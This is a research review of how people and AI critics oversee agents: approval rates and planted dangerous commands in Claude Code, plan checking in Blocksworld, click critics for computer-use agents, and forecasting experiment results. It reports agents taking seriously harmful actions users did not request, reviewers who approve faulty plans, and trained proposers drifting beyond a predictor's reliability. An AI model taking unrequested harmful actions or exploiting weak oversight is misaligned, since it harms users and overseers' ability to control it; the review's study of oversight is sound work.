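The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so current models may do better. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only the best model at each date.

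### How often people approve an agent's requests

People who use coding agents make quicker judgements each time the agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. When Anthropic first described Claude Code's auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

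The approval rate alone is a very poor measure of attention, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous, and a user approves 97% of all requests. Suppose she also catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the same share that Anthropic's paid testers caught. If she started catching all of them and changed nothing else, her approval rate would fall only to about 96.6%.

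The 97% figure also leaves out requests that users never see. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve some commands automatically. For 43% of users, these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

Comparing different kinds of request is a little more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically, and they seem to give more thought to a plan than to a single command. But a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something different, whereas there is little to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects differences in what people have to decide as well as in how much attention they pay.

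Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting dangerous commands for its 1,053 testers to catch. The testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but it may also occur because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so careless testers are over-represented in the later results.

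The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. Auto mode alone blocked 937 of the commands, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have blocked only six more.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

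## Judging plans before they are carried out

A reviewer who approves a single command can look at the system as it is now. In a plan, every action after the first will happen in a situation that doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer judging the fifth step has to work out what the first four will have changed.

### What makes a plan valid

Researchers in automated planning describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and its effects, the facts that it changes. A plan is a sequence of such actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition of a valid plan. Let *γ*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when someone takes action *a* in state *s*. It exists only if the preconditions of *a* hold in *s*. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that starts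 from state *s*₀ is executable if every state

*s*ₜ = *γ*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

exists, up to *s*ₙ. The plan is valid if it is executable and *s*ₙ satisfies the goal.

Many experiments use Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is on the table, nothing is on *x*, the hand is empty | The hand holds *x* |
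| Put down *x* | The hand holds *x* | *x* is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*, nothing is on *x*, the hand is empty | The hand holds *x*, nothing is on *y* |
| Stack *x* on *y* | The hand holds *x*, nothing is on *y* | *x* is on *y*, the hand is empty |

Suppose that block C sits on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An AI proposes six steps:

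| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Yes | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Yes | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | Yes | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Yes | A is on B; B and C are on the table |
| 5 | Pick up B | No, because A is on B | None |
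| 6 | Stack B on C | Never reached | None |

Step 5 of the plan is impossible because step 4 puts A on top of B. A quick reading can miss this, since the plan frees A and includes both stacking moves that the goal requires. Moving steps 5 and 6 ahead of steps 3 and 4 gives a valid plan with the same six actions.

A reviewer can check a plan like this in one pass by comparing each action's preconditions with the current state, updating the state after each action, and comparing the final state with the goal. A program called VAL does this automatically, and several of the experiments below use its results as the correct answers. Finding a plan can be much harder because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to almost 59 million with ten.

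When the problem description is complete, the reviewer has all the information it needs, so a wrong verdict must come from careless checking. But for tasks in a home or on a website, nobody has written down every precondition. For example, the rules for pouring tea may not mention that the cup must be upright, so a reviewer who checks every listed rule can still approve a plan that spills the tea.

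### GPT-4 as a checker of its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could catch mistakes in its own plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. The model wrote a plan, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 55 problems this way, compared with 40 in a single attempt and 88 when VAL, a program that checks plans, did the judging. Among the final plans, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones.

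That 84% false acceptance rate overstates how often GPT-4 accepted wrong plans. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, and only the last plan for each problem counted. The average problem took about 3.5 plans, so the figures leave out roughly 250 plans that GPT-4 rejected, many of them presumably wrong. Retrying until the reviewer approves a plan selects for the reviewer's mistakes, much as training does.

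Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on a fixed set of Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 wrong plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 right ones (15%). The wrong plans included 100 random sequences of actions, which are easy to reject. GPT-4 caught 25 of the 40 plans that it had written itself and that contained an impossible step. It was also supposed to name the first impossible action and the precondition that failed, but it got this right for none of the 40.

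The group also used a version of Blocksworld with the same rules but unrelated names, such as "succumb" for an action. GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans in this version. A reviewer that only applied the rules would have done equally well with either set of names, so GPT-4 was probably relying on what it knew about blocks.

### Checking every precondition in turn

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got much better results from a similar loop. Their prompt gives the reviewing model the rules and tells it to go through every action, looking up the preconditions, checking whether they hold, and writing out the resulting state. Like the certificates for code, this requires the reviewer to write out its work where it might otherwise make an unchecked assumption.

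On problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% at the first attempt and 89.3% after critiquing its own plans, taking the majority verdict of five critiques each time. When VAL, whose verdicts are perfect, judged the plans instead, the model solved 91.5%, only about two points more.

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt, one after another, and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, using a single critique per plan.

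| Instructions to the reviewing model | Solved at first attempt | Solved after up to ten critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of Blocksworld | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without the order to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last version still included the instruction to reason step by step, but almost all of the benefit was gone. Calls to the model also fell from about 6,100 to 3,400. The loop ends when the model approves a plan, so the model was approving plans much sooner.

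The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that self-critique helped in ordinary Blocksworld, although Kambhampati's group found that it hurt results in the renamed version and in two other kinds of puzzle. The prompt seems to explain much of the difference in Blocksworld. GPT-4's judging prompt didn't prescribe a method for checking plans, and Gemini gained only 1.4 points with a similarly open prompt.

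The detailed instructions helped some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve at Blocksworld. On a renamed version like the one GPT-4 failed on, Gemini rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about what it scored when VAL, a perfect checker, judged its plans. Most of its remaining failures there must therefore have come from writing plans rather than judging them.

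False acceptance was still the most common error in the reviews, and false rejection was rare. With three to seven blocks, the model reached 92.7% with VAL and 13 points less with its own critiques. Bohnet and colleagues mostly report how many problems the whole loop solved, which depends on the planner as well as the reviewer.

### Losing track of the state

A reviewer who follows a plan step by step must track the state correctly to the end. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with models from 2026, measures a simple form of this skill. A model gets a full description of a grid world and a list of moves, and must predict the agent's final position and direction. Kimi-K2.5 was right 98.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 92.1%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and Llama 4 Scout 54.9%.

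Almost all of the stronger models' errors came on long sequences. With one to three moves, all four models scored at least 94%. With 26 or more, Kimi scored 93%, Opus 77%, GPT-5.4 47% and Scout 5%. Even a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will follow 26 moves without an error only 77% of the time. The task is easier than checking a plan, because a model can often work out the final position from the moves without looking at what else is in the grid.

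Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents that acted one step at a time on 40 solvable tasks, including Blocksworld, parcel deliveries, server management and hospital beds. An attempt ended if the agent tried an impossible action. In one set-up, a second call to the same model acted as a critic and reviewed every action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic rejected some proposals, but each rejection used up a turn, and 15% of attempts ran out of turns, compared with 0.6% without a critic.

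This critic saw only what the agent had already seen and could not look up the current state. The agents could look it up, but did so before only about 7% of their actions. Some of the critic's mistakes may therefore have come from missing information that one query could have supplied. Current models may also make better critics than those tested. The researchers chose older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because these methods were designed for such models.

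In another of their methods, a model criticised its own complete plan. It was unlikely to catch impossible steps, because the researchers allowed it to report only mechanical faults, such as unknown names and arguments in the wrong order. They set this limit because earlier work had found that models were unreliable at criticising the logic of their own plans.

Ten further tasks had no valid plan. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. Across all methods, the models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and the agents with a critic never did. Reviewing one action at a time is poorly suited to detecting this, because each action may be possible even though no sequence of them can reach the goal.

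### Plans for a kitchen

For household tasks, the reviewer has to supply preconditions that nobody wrote down. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot's plan to make tea: look at a timer, heat the water, get a cup ready, pour the tea, sweeten it, stir it, pour it again and serve it. The second pouring is needless, and the plan never puts a tea bag or leaves in the cup. The reviewer can see this without a list of rules, but has to know how people make tea.

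VerifyLLM first translates the task into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. A language model then checks each action in the plan alongside its neighbours and decides whether to keep it, move it, remove it or add a missing step before it. In the tea example, it removes the second pouring and adds a tea bag.

The researchers compared reference plans with plans that a very small model had written for everyday tasks. With Claude as the reviewer, the average number of ordering errors per plan fell from 16.5 to 9.5. The number of missing actions fell only from 10.3 to 10.2, so the system rarely added the steps that a real plan lacked, although it did so in the tea example.

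Even the improvement in ordering is hard to interpret. The measure compares the two plans position by position, so one extra step at the start can make every later step count as misplaced. A shorter plan also has fewer positions to get wrong, and an empty plan would have no ordering errors. Nobody ran the corrected plans to see if they worked.

The logical formula contributed little, since removing it raised ordering errors only from 9.5 to 9.8. The formula for the tea may show why. It requires that heating the water, adding the tea and serving each happen at some point, but does not specify the order.

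### Imagining the result

A robot's reviewer can also predict the scene after each step. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) tests this with a small robot arm that moves four coloured blocks. GPT-4o looks at the camera image and proposes three plans. A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene changes, then predicts the result of each step as image features rather than a picture. A critic judges whether each predicted scene could follow from the one before it and whether the last one meets the goal. The arm carries out the best plan that passes. If no plan passes after two rounds of replanning, the arm carries out an unverified one.

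Eze and Crick compared their own world model with an earlier one, RLA-WM. The critic had approved every plan that the arm carried out with their model, and 62% of those it carried out with RLA-WM. These approval rates alone don't measure accuracy. But 95% of the plans carried out with RLA-WM were correct, so about a third of them were correct plans that the critic had failed to approve.

In a separate, more direct test, each model ranked the possible plans for 42 real scenes. Eze and Crick's model put a correct plan first in 71% of the scenes and RLA-WM in 24%, while a random choice would have been right in about 6%. Both did better when given a simulated copy of the scene in the style of their training images, scoring 98% and 71% respectively.

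They attribute the gap to two changes in design:

- RLA-WM compresses a command such as "place the red block to the left of the blue block" into a single summary, which makes it hard to connect the words with particular parts of the image. The newer model links the words to individual patches of the image.
- RLA-WM predicts from the current frame alone, so it loses a block when the gripper covers it. The newer model also uses earlier frames.

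In a simulated nut-assembly task, the newer model succeeded 58% of the time, but only about 30% when either change was removed. RLA-WM succeeded 43% of the time. However, plans approved by the critic succeeded 76% of the time with RLA-WM and only 62% with the newer model. The critic rejected 70% of plans with RLA-WM, which often ran out of attempts, and 49% with the newer model. The newer model did better overall partly because fewer of its plans were rejected, although more of its approved plans failed.

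On a real robot arm, Verify2Act completed 83% of 60 attempts, compared with 53% for GPT-4o alone. Rejecting bad plans can explain only a little of that gain, because GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 93% of its attempts. Most of the gain came from fewer mistakes in grasping and placing blocks, even though both systems used the same movement skills. The checked plans may have been easier to carry out, or the difference may be due to chance.

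### Judging a click before it happens

Agents that use a computer through its screen also need reviewers, since a click on "Send" or "Delete" may be impossible to undo. These reviewers make the same kind of judgement as the step-by-step approval used in training, but they give it to the agent while it works.

The agent usually proposes an action in two parts, a description such as "double-click the folder" and the coordinates of the click. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier critics rely too much on the description, and so approve actions that have a sensible description but the wrong coordinates. The paper's critic, HiViG, is given the screenshot with a mark where the click would land. It identifies what is under the mark, predicts what the click will do, and then judges whether that helps with the task.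 To make HiViG rely less on the description, the researchers hid the description in 30% of the training examples. When HiViG rejects an action, it explains the problem so that the agent can try again.

With HiViG as its critic, Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate on web, phone and Windows tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. An earlier critic, GUI-Critic-R1, lowered it from 41.4% to 36.1%. GUI-Critic-R1 was built for phones, but it lowered the success rate on phone tasks too, from 58.0% to 53.6%. HiViG also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved, so some of its gain may come from better memory rather than better reviews.

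Examples of wrong actions for training critics are hard to find, because most recorded sessions show people doing things correctly. For *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) made about 150,000 wrong actions by altering right ones. In the altered versions, the agent typed before selecting the text field, continued from a wrong page instead of going back, stopped too early or too late, or clicked the wrong item. The team wanted a specialised critic partly because earlier work had found that general-purpose models tend to accept whatever the agent proposes. During training, their critic sometimes gave reasons for accepting an action and then rejected it, so they added a reward for verdicts that matched the reasons. The critic raised one agent's success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, from 29.2% to 31.0%.

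These success rates don't show how often a critic approves a wrong click or rejects a right one. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) comes closer by comparing critics with human experts on 200 steps. A critic that judged actions in advance agreed with the experts about 89% of the time, and one that also saw the next screenshot agreed about 91% of the time. The first critic judged whether the action was reasonable and the second whether it had worked, so the small gap doesn't show that seeing the result makes little difference. With only 200 steps, the gap could also be chance.

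*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examines 65 steps that a critic misjudged in recorded sessions. In 41.5% of them, the critic had too little knowledge of the application. For example, it treated the password manager as the place to find cookie settings, and it used the wrong symbol to refer to another sheet in a spreadsheet. It misread the screen in 23.1% of the cases, for instance by taking a later date for an earlier one. In another 18.5%, it missed a requirement stated in the task. Checking each requirement in turn might have prevented these mistakes.

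## Predicting the results of experiments

A careful reviewer can tell whether a Blocksworld plan is valid because the rules fix what each action does. Judging an experiment in advance requires a forecast, since a reviewer may understand every line of the proposal and still not know the result.

Most of the recent evidence comes from machine learning, where AI systems now propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. An experiment here usually tests a change to how a model is built or trained, and its result is a score.

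### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing methods from an AI conference paper had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. One pair, for example, was two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The descriptions of the methods left out all results. The main model was GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, and each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method that appeared after that date.

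The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers. This system chose the better idea 77% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. Other leading models of the time scored about the same, and the paper describes these results as no better than random guessing.

That description depends on how the researchers scored the models. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. Flipping a coin for each verdict would score 25%, and always choosing the first idea would score 0%. To score 50% by luck, a model would need a fixed but irrelevant preference, such as for the idea with the longer name. GPT-4.1's 51.9% therefore doesn't show that it was guessing. If it contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, for example,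 it was right on about 65% of the others.

Published papers may also make the task too easy, because researchers rarely publish a method that loses to the older ones they compare it with. A model could therefore do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a model suggest other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. The system was right 68.5% of the time on average when a shortcut pointed to the wrong idea, compared with 81.3% when it pointed to the right one. A preference for complex or specialised ideas lowered accuracy most, but the system was still right about 61% of the time when that preference was misleading.

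For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority verdict counted. The panels were right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points (√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of pairs). The 15-point gap is about one and a half times its own standard error, so it could be due to chance. The best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, would have given 27 correct verdicts in total, two fewer than the system.

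The counting rule was apparently stricter for the system than for the experts, which strengthens the system's result. The system had to be right in both orders, while the experts gave one verdict per pair and would have scored 50% by guessing. The experts seem to have found the task very hard. Each agreed with the majority of their own panel 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people flipping coins.

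### Training on outcomes and training on reasoning

GPT-4.1's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. Training it only on which idea had won raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. Wen and colleagues also tried teaching it to reason. They had the model write several arguments about each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and trained it on one of the remaining arguments. Its accuracy fell to 48%.

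This kind of training works well in mathematics, where a bad argument seldom leads to the right number, but when there are only two possible answers, it leads to the right one about half the time. GPT-4.1 was not good at the task to begin with, so many of the arguments that survived the filter were probably right by luck, and the model learned to write more like them. The outcomes themselves were reliable, and 6,000 of them were enough for the model to learn which kinds of ideas tend to work. But the resulting reviewer gives verdicts without reasons, so nobody can check how it reached them.

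A model also needs some knowledge of the field to learn from outcomes. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

The hardest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 of the comparisons (63.6%), with a standard error of more than 8 percentage points. That is promising but not strong evidence that it works on new ideas.

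### Predicting the size of an improvement

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't tell a researcher whether either is worth running. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked current models to predict each experiment's score.

The researchers started from working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, proposed 288 changes to these programs and carried them out. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to look reasonable but make it worse. Five models then read the task, the program, its current score and the edited code, and predicted the new score. Dropping failed runs and unusable answers left 269 changes to analyse. The researchers measured every score change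 in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

Their main measure is *R*², which shows how closely the predictions follow the outcomes. Plot the predicted change for each idea against the actual change and draw the straight line that fits the points best. Then

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̂ᵢ*)² / Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the prediction for idea *i*, *p̂ᵢ* is the height of the line at that idea's actual change, and *p̄* is the average prediction. *R*² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the predictions are uncorrelated with the outcomes. It equals the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so swapping the axes doesn't change it.

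A model that predicted exactly half of every change would still have an *R*² of 1, so the slope of the line matters too. The table gives the published slope of predictions against outcomes. It also gives the slope of outcomes against predictions, which is *R*² divided by the published slope.

| Model | *R*² | Slope, predictions against outcomes | Slope, outcomes against predictions | Right direction |
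|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 69% |

The predictions of the best model, Opus 5.5, explained about half the variance in outcomes. Bansal and colleagues stress that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average.

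This is not a reason to scale the predictions up, because a forecaster who lacks some of the relevant facts should predict smaller changes than actually occur. The best forecast for the roll of a die, for example, is always 3.5, even when the roll turns out to be 6. For someone using the predictions, the relevant slope is that of actual results on predicted ones, which is also below 1. When Opus's prediction for one idea was 1σ higher than for another, the actual difference was only about 0.8σ on average. Opus's predictions were therefore slightly too bold, and those of the other models were more so.

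Opus predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. According to the published counts, about 43% of all the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a drop would have been right at most 57% of the time. Many of the mistakes involved score changes so small that their direction may have been due to chance, and every model did better when the researchers excluded them.

Some results are easy to predict if the reader notices the right detail. In one competition, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit succeeded. Fable proposed telling the program whether the data named the person who gave the pizza, since a named giver strongly suggests that the request succeeded. The score improved by 2.75σ. Opus had predicted a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi had predicted a drop. In another competition, about recognising dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra tried to make the score worse by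 proposing a much stronger penalty on large weights in part of the model. Opus predicted a drop of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

Accuracy also varied a lot between competitions. Opus had an *R*² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's *R*² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. So a reviewer's accuracy on one kind of experiment is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

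Longer reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. Opus's *R*² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Kimi and GLM did not improve. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

The mix of ideas probably inflates these figures somewhat. *R*² tends to be higher when outcomes differ widely, and the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to fail. A research agent that only tries to improve its score would produce ideas that are harder to tell apart.

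### When the same experiment gives different results

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they don't know how much of the unexplained half was predictable. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same program can score differently each time it runs. The proposal doesn't determine these choices, so no reader can predict their effect on the score.

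*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) mainly tests how well a model designs experiments. The model describes what to try, and a separate coding agent implements and runs it. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' results with less than half the computing time, although the estimate is uncertain and the model could be between 1.15 and 4.37 times as efficient as the experts.

For a further test, the researchers took 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed in these runs, and asked models to predict their scores. Each model saw the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores. The size of the error depends on the task, so Jaffe and Sherburn scaled it:

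scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores

Suppose the earlier scores in a run were 3.10, 3.04 and 3.06. They changed by 0.06 and then by 0.02, or 0.04 on average. If a model predicts 3.00 for the next experiment and the result is 3.02, the scaled error is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. The researchers capped each scaled error at 2 to keep a few very large errors from dominating the average.

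Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. A useful forecaster has to do better than both. To find the noise floor, the lower limit on this error, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each, changing only the random choices. Even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have had an error of 0.211.

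The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, reaching roughly 0.41. They may be closer to the limit than that suggests, because the floor leaves out the noise that arises when two programmers implement the same description correctly but differently. Bansal and colleagues found this made little difference when the idea was precise. Of 66 ideas that two models each implemented, 58 gave results within 0.25σ of each other. The exceptions included vague ideas, for which the two models made different choices.

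Models have improved more slowly at forecasting results than at designing experiments. Their average forecasting error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if that trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. On TasteVal's main test, by contrast, their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Noise can also make a correct forecast look wrong, as when a reviewer rightly predicts that a change will do nothing but a single lucky run shows a gain. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

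### What past results add

The models in TasteVal could see earlier results from the same run, while those that judged the Kaggle programs had only the current score. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such results help. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings, including training small language models, improving a model's mathematical ability and making a model respond faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from changes it had not seen, with and without records of other experiments in the same setting.

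The table reports the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the changes with the actual one. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. "Nearest neighbours" is a simple formula that uses the most similar past experiments to predict the gain.

| Setting | Records supplied | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
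|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 100M-parameter language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a model's responses | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised Opus's correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. In four of the five settings, the simple formula ranked changes better than Opus did without records, so a large part of the benefit comes from having similar experiments to look up. With the records, Opus still outperformed the formula in every setting.

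Records from other settings helped less. When Opus saw only experiments from four language-model settings, its average correlation in the fifth rose from 0.628 to 0.729. The nearest-neighbours formula did badly, averaging 0.36, because a change that helps one model may do nothing for another. In one case, the formula predicted a gain from a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, because similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings. But the model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus had predicted this result almost exactly without any records.

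Wang and colleagues also compared adding records with other ways of improving a forecast, in the first setting in the table. Raising Opus's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.892. Among the 13 models they then tried, the worst with records (0.638) did slightly better than the best without them (0.621). If a team has a few hundred past results from the same setting, showing them to the reviewer will probably help more than using a better reviewer.

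Another option is to train a small model on past runs. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that reads a machine-learning program and predicts everything it will print, including crashes and the final score. It matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models that were only prompted.

Even imperfect forecasts can save time. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a language model choose which of a research agent's candidate solutions to run, based on the plans, the code and earlier solutions. The agent then needed about 15 hours to reach the performance it otherwise reached in 24, and its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729, so running some code still provided information that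 reading did not.

### Using predicted results as a reward

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such forecasts to train a model to propose better experiments. They estimate that a typical training run needs scores for 25,600 proposals, and that carrying them all out could take more than a million hours of processor time. So a second model used the records of 100 real experiments to predict the gain from each proposal, and the first model's reward depended on that prediction.

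Training the proposing model made the predictor less reliable, as it can with any other reviewer, because the proposals became less like the ones in the records. When the records were never updated, the predictor ended up ranking proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues therefore paused training from time to time, ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the real results to the records, which largely preserved the quality of the rankings.

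With these corrections, the trained model's proposals produced more than twice the average gain of proposals from GPT-6-sol, a stronger general model, on new tasks with standard language models. But 39% of the trained model's proposals still made the language model worse, compared with 70% before training.

### Experiments in the natural sciences

A reader can learn nearly everything about what will happen in a machine-learning experiment from its code. A description of a laboratory experiment leaves out much more, such as impurities in a sample or differences between two batches of cells. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and experts can predict the results of such experiments. Its 405 questions are about the results of studies in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers that first appeared after March 2025. The models could not search the web.

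The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts in the relevant fields about 20%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options. The rest required an explanation or a number within a range that experts considered close enough. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting all the others wrong would give an overall score of about 10% to 13%, and the weakest models did little better than that.

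The newest of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for later models. It is hard to guess how much better they would do. On TasteVal's main test, Opus 5.5 is about 19 times as efficient as Opus 4.5, but models' forecasts of results have improved much more gradually.

The experts and the best models were about equally accurate, but only the experts could tell which of their answers to trust. Experts and models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Their confidence ratings were no more useful, and they often gave wrong answers a 4 or 5.

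This matters more in practice than a few points of accuracy, because a laboratory could skip or postpone the experiments whose results its experts consider highly predictable and spend its money on the others. The models' ratings don't identify any group of experiments that would be safe to skip. However, the experts' advantage covers only a minority of cases. If they were right on 80% of the questions they gave the top rating and at least 5% of the rest, but only 20% overall, they gave the top rating to at most a fifth of the questions.

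The models also did better on the questions that experts rated as predictable, even though the models' own ratings didn't identify those questions. A laboratory could therefore ask an expert which experiments are predictable and rely on a model's forecasts only for those. This might take the expert less time than working out the answers, though the study did not measure it.

Sehwag and colleagues found that giving the models background facts selected by experts raised forecast accuracy by about 3 points on average. Some of the benefit came from facts that were already part of the models' knowledge, since most models did worse when the researchers left those facts out. Apparently the models did not always apply these facts where they were relevant. Most models did worse with background notes they had written themselves than with no notes.

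Models were most accurate on multiple-choice questions and least accurate on questions that asked for a number. Their accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for a written answer. A scientist planning an experiment usually has no list of possible results, so the multiple-choice scores overstate how well models would do in practice. The experts got only 9% of the chemistry questions right, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

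### Earlier work in neuroscience and social science

Some earlier studies reported much better forecasts, partly because they set easier tasks. In a neuroscience study by Luo and colleagues (2025), models beat human experts at telling the real abstract of a published paper from a copy with altered results. But Wen and colleagues point out that the background and methods were the same in both versions, and that even a small fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7B, got more than 80% right. A model can pick the real abstract by noticing which results fit the rest of the text, but someone planning an experiment doesn't have an abstract that already includes the results.

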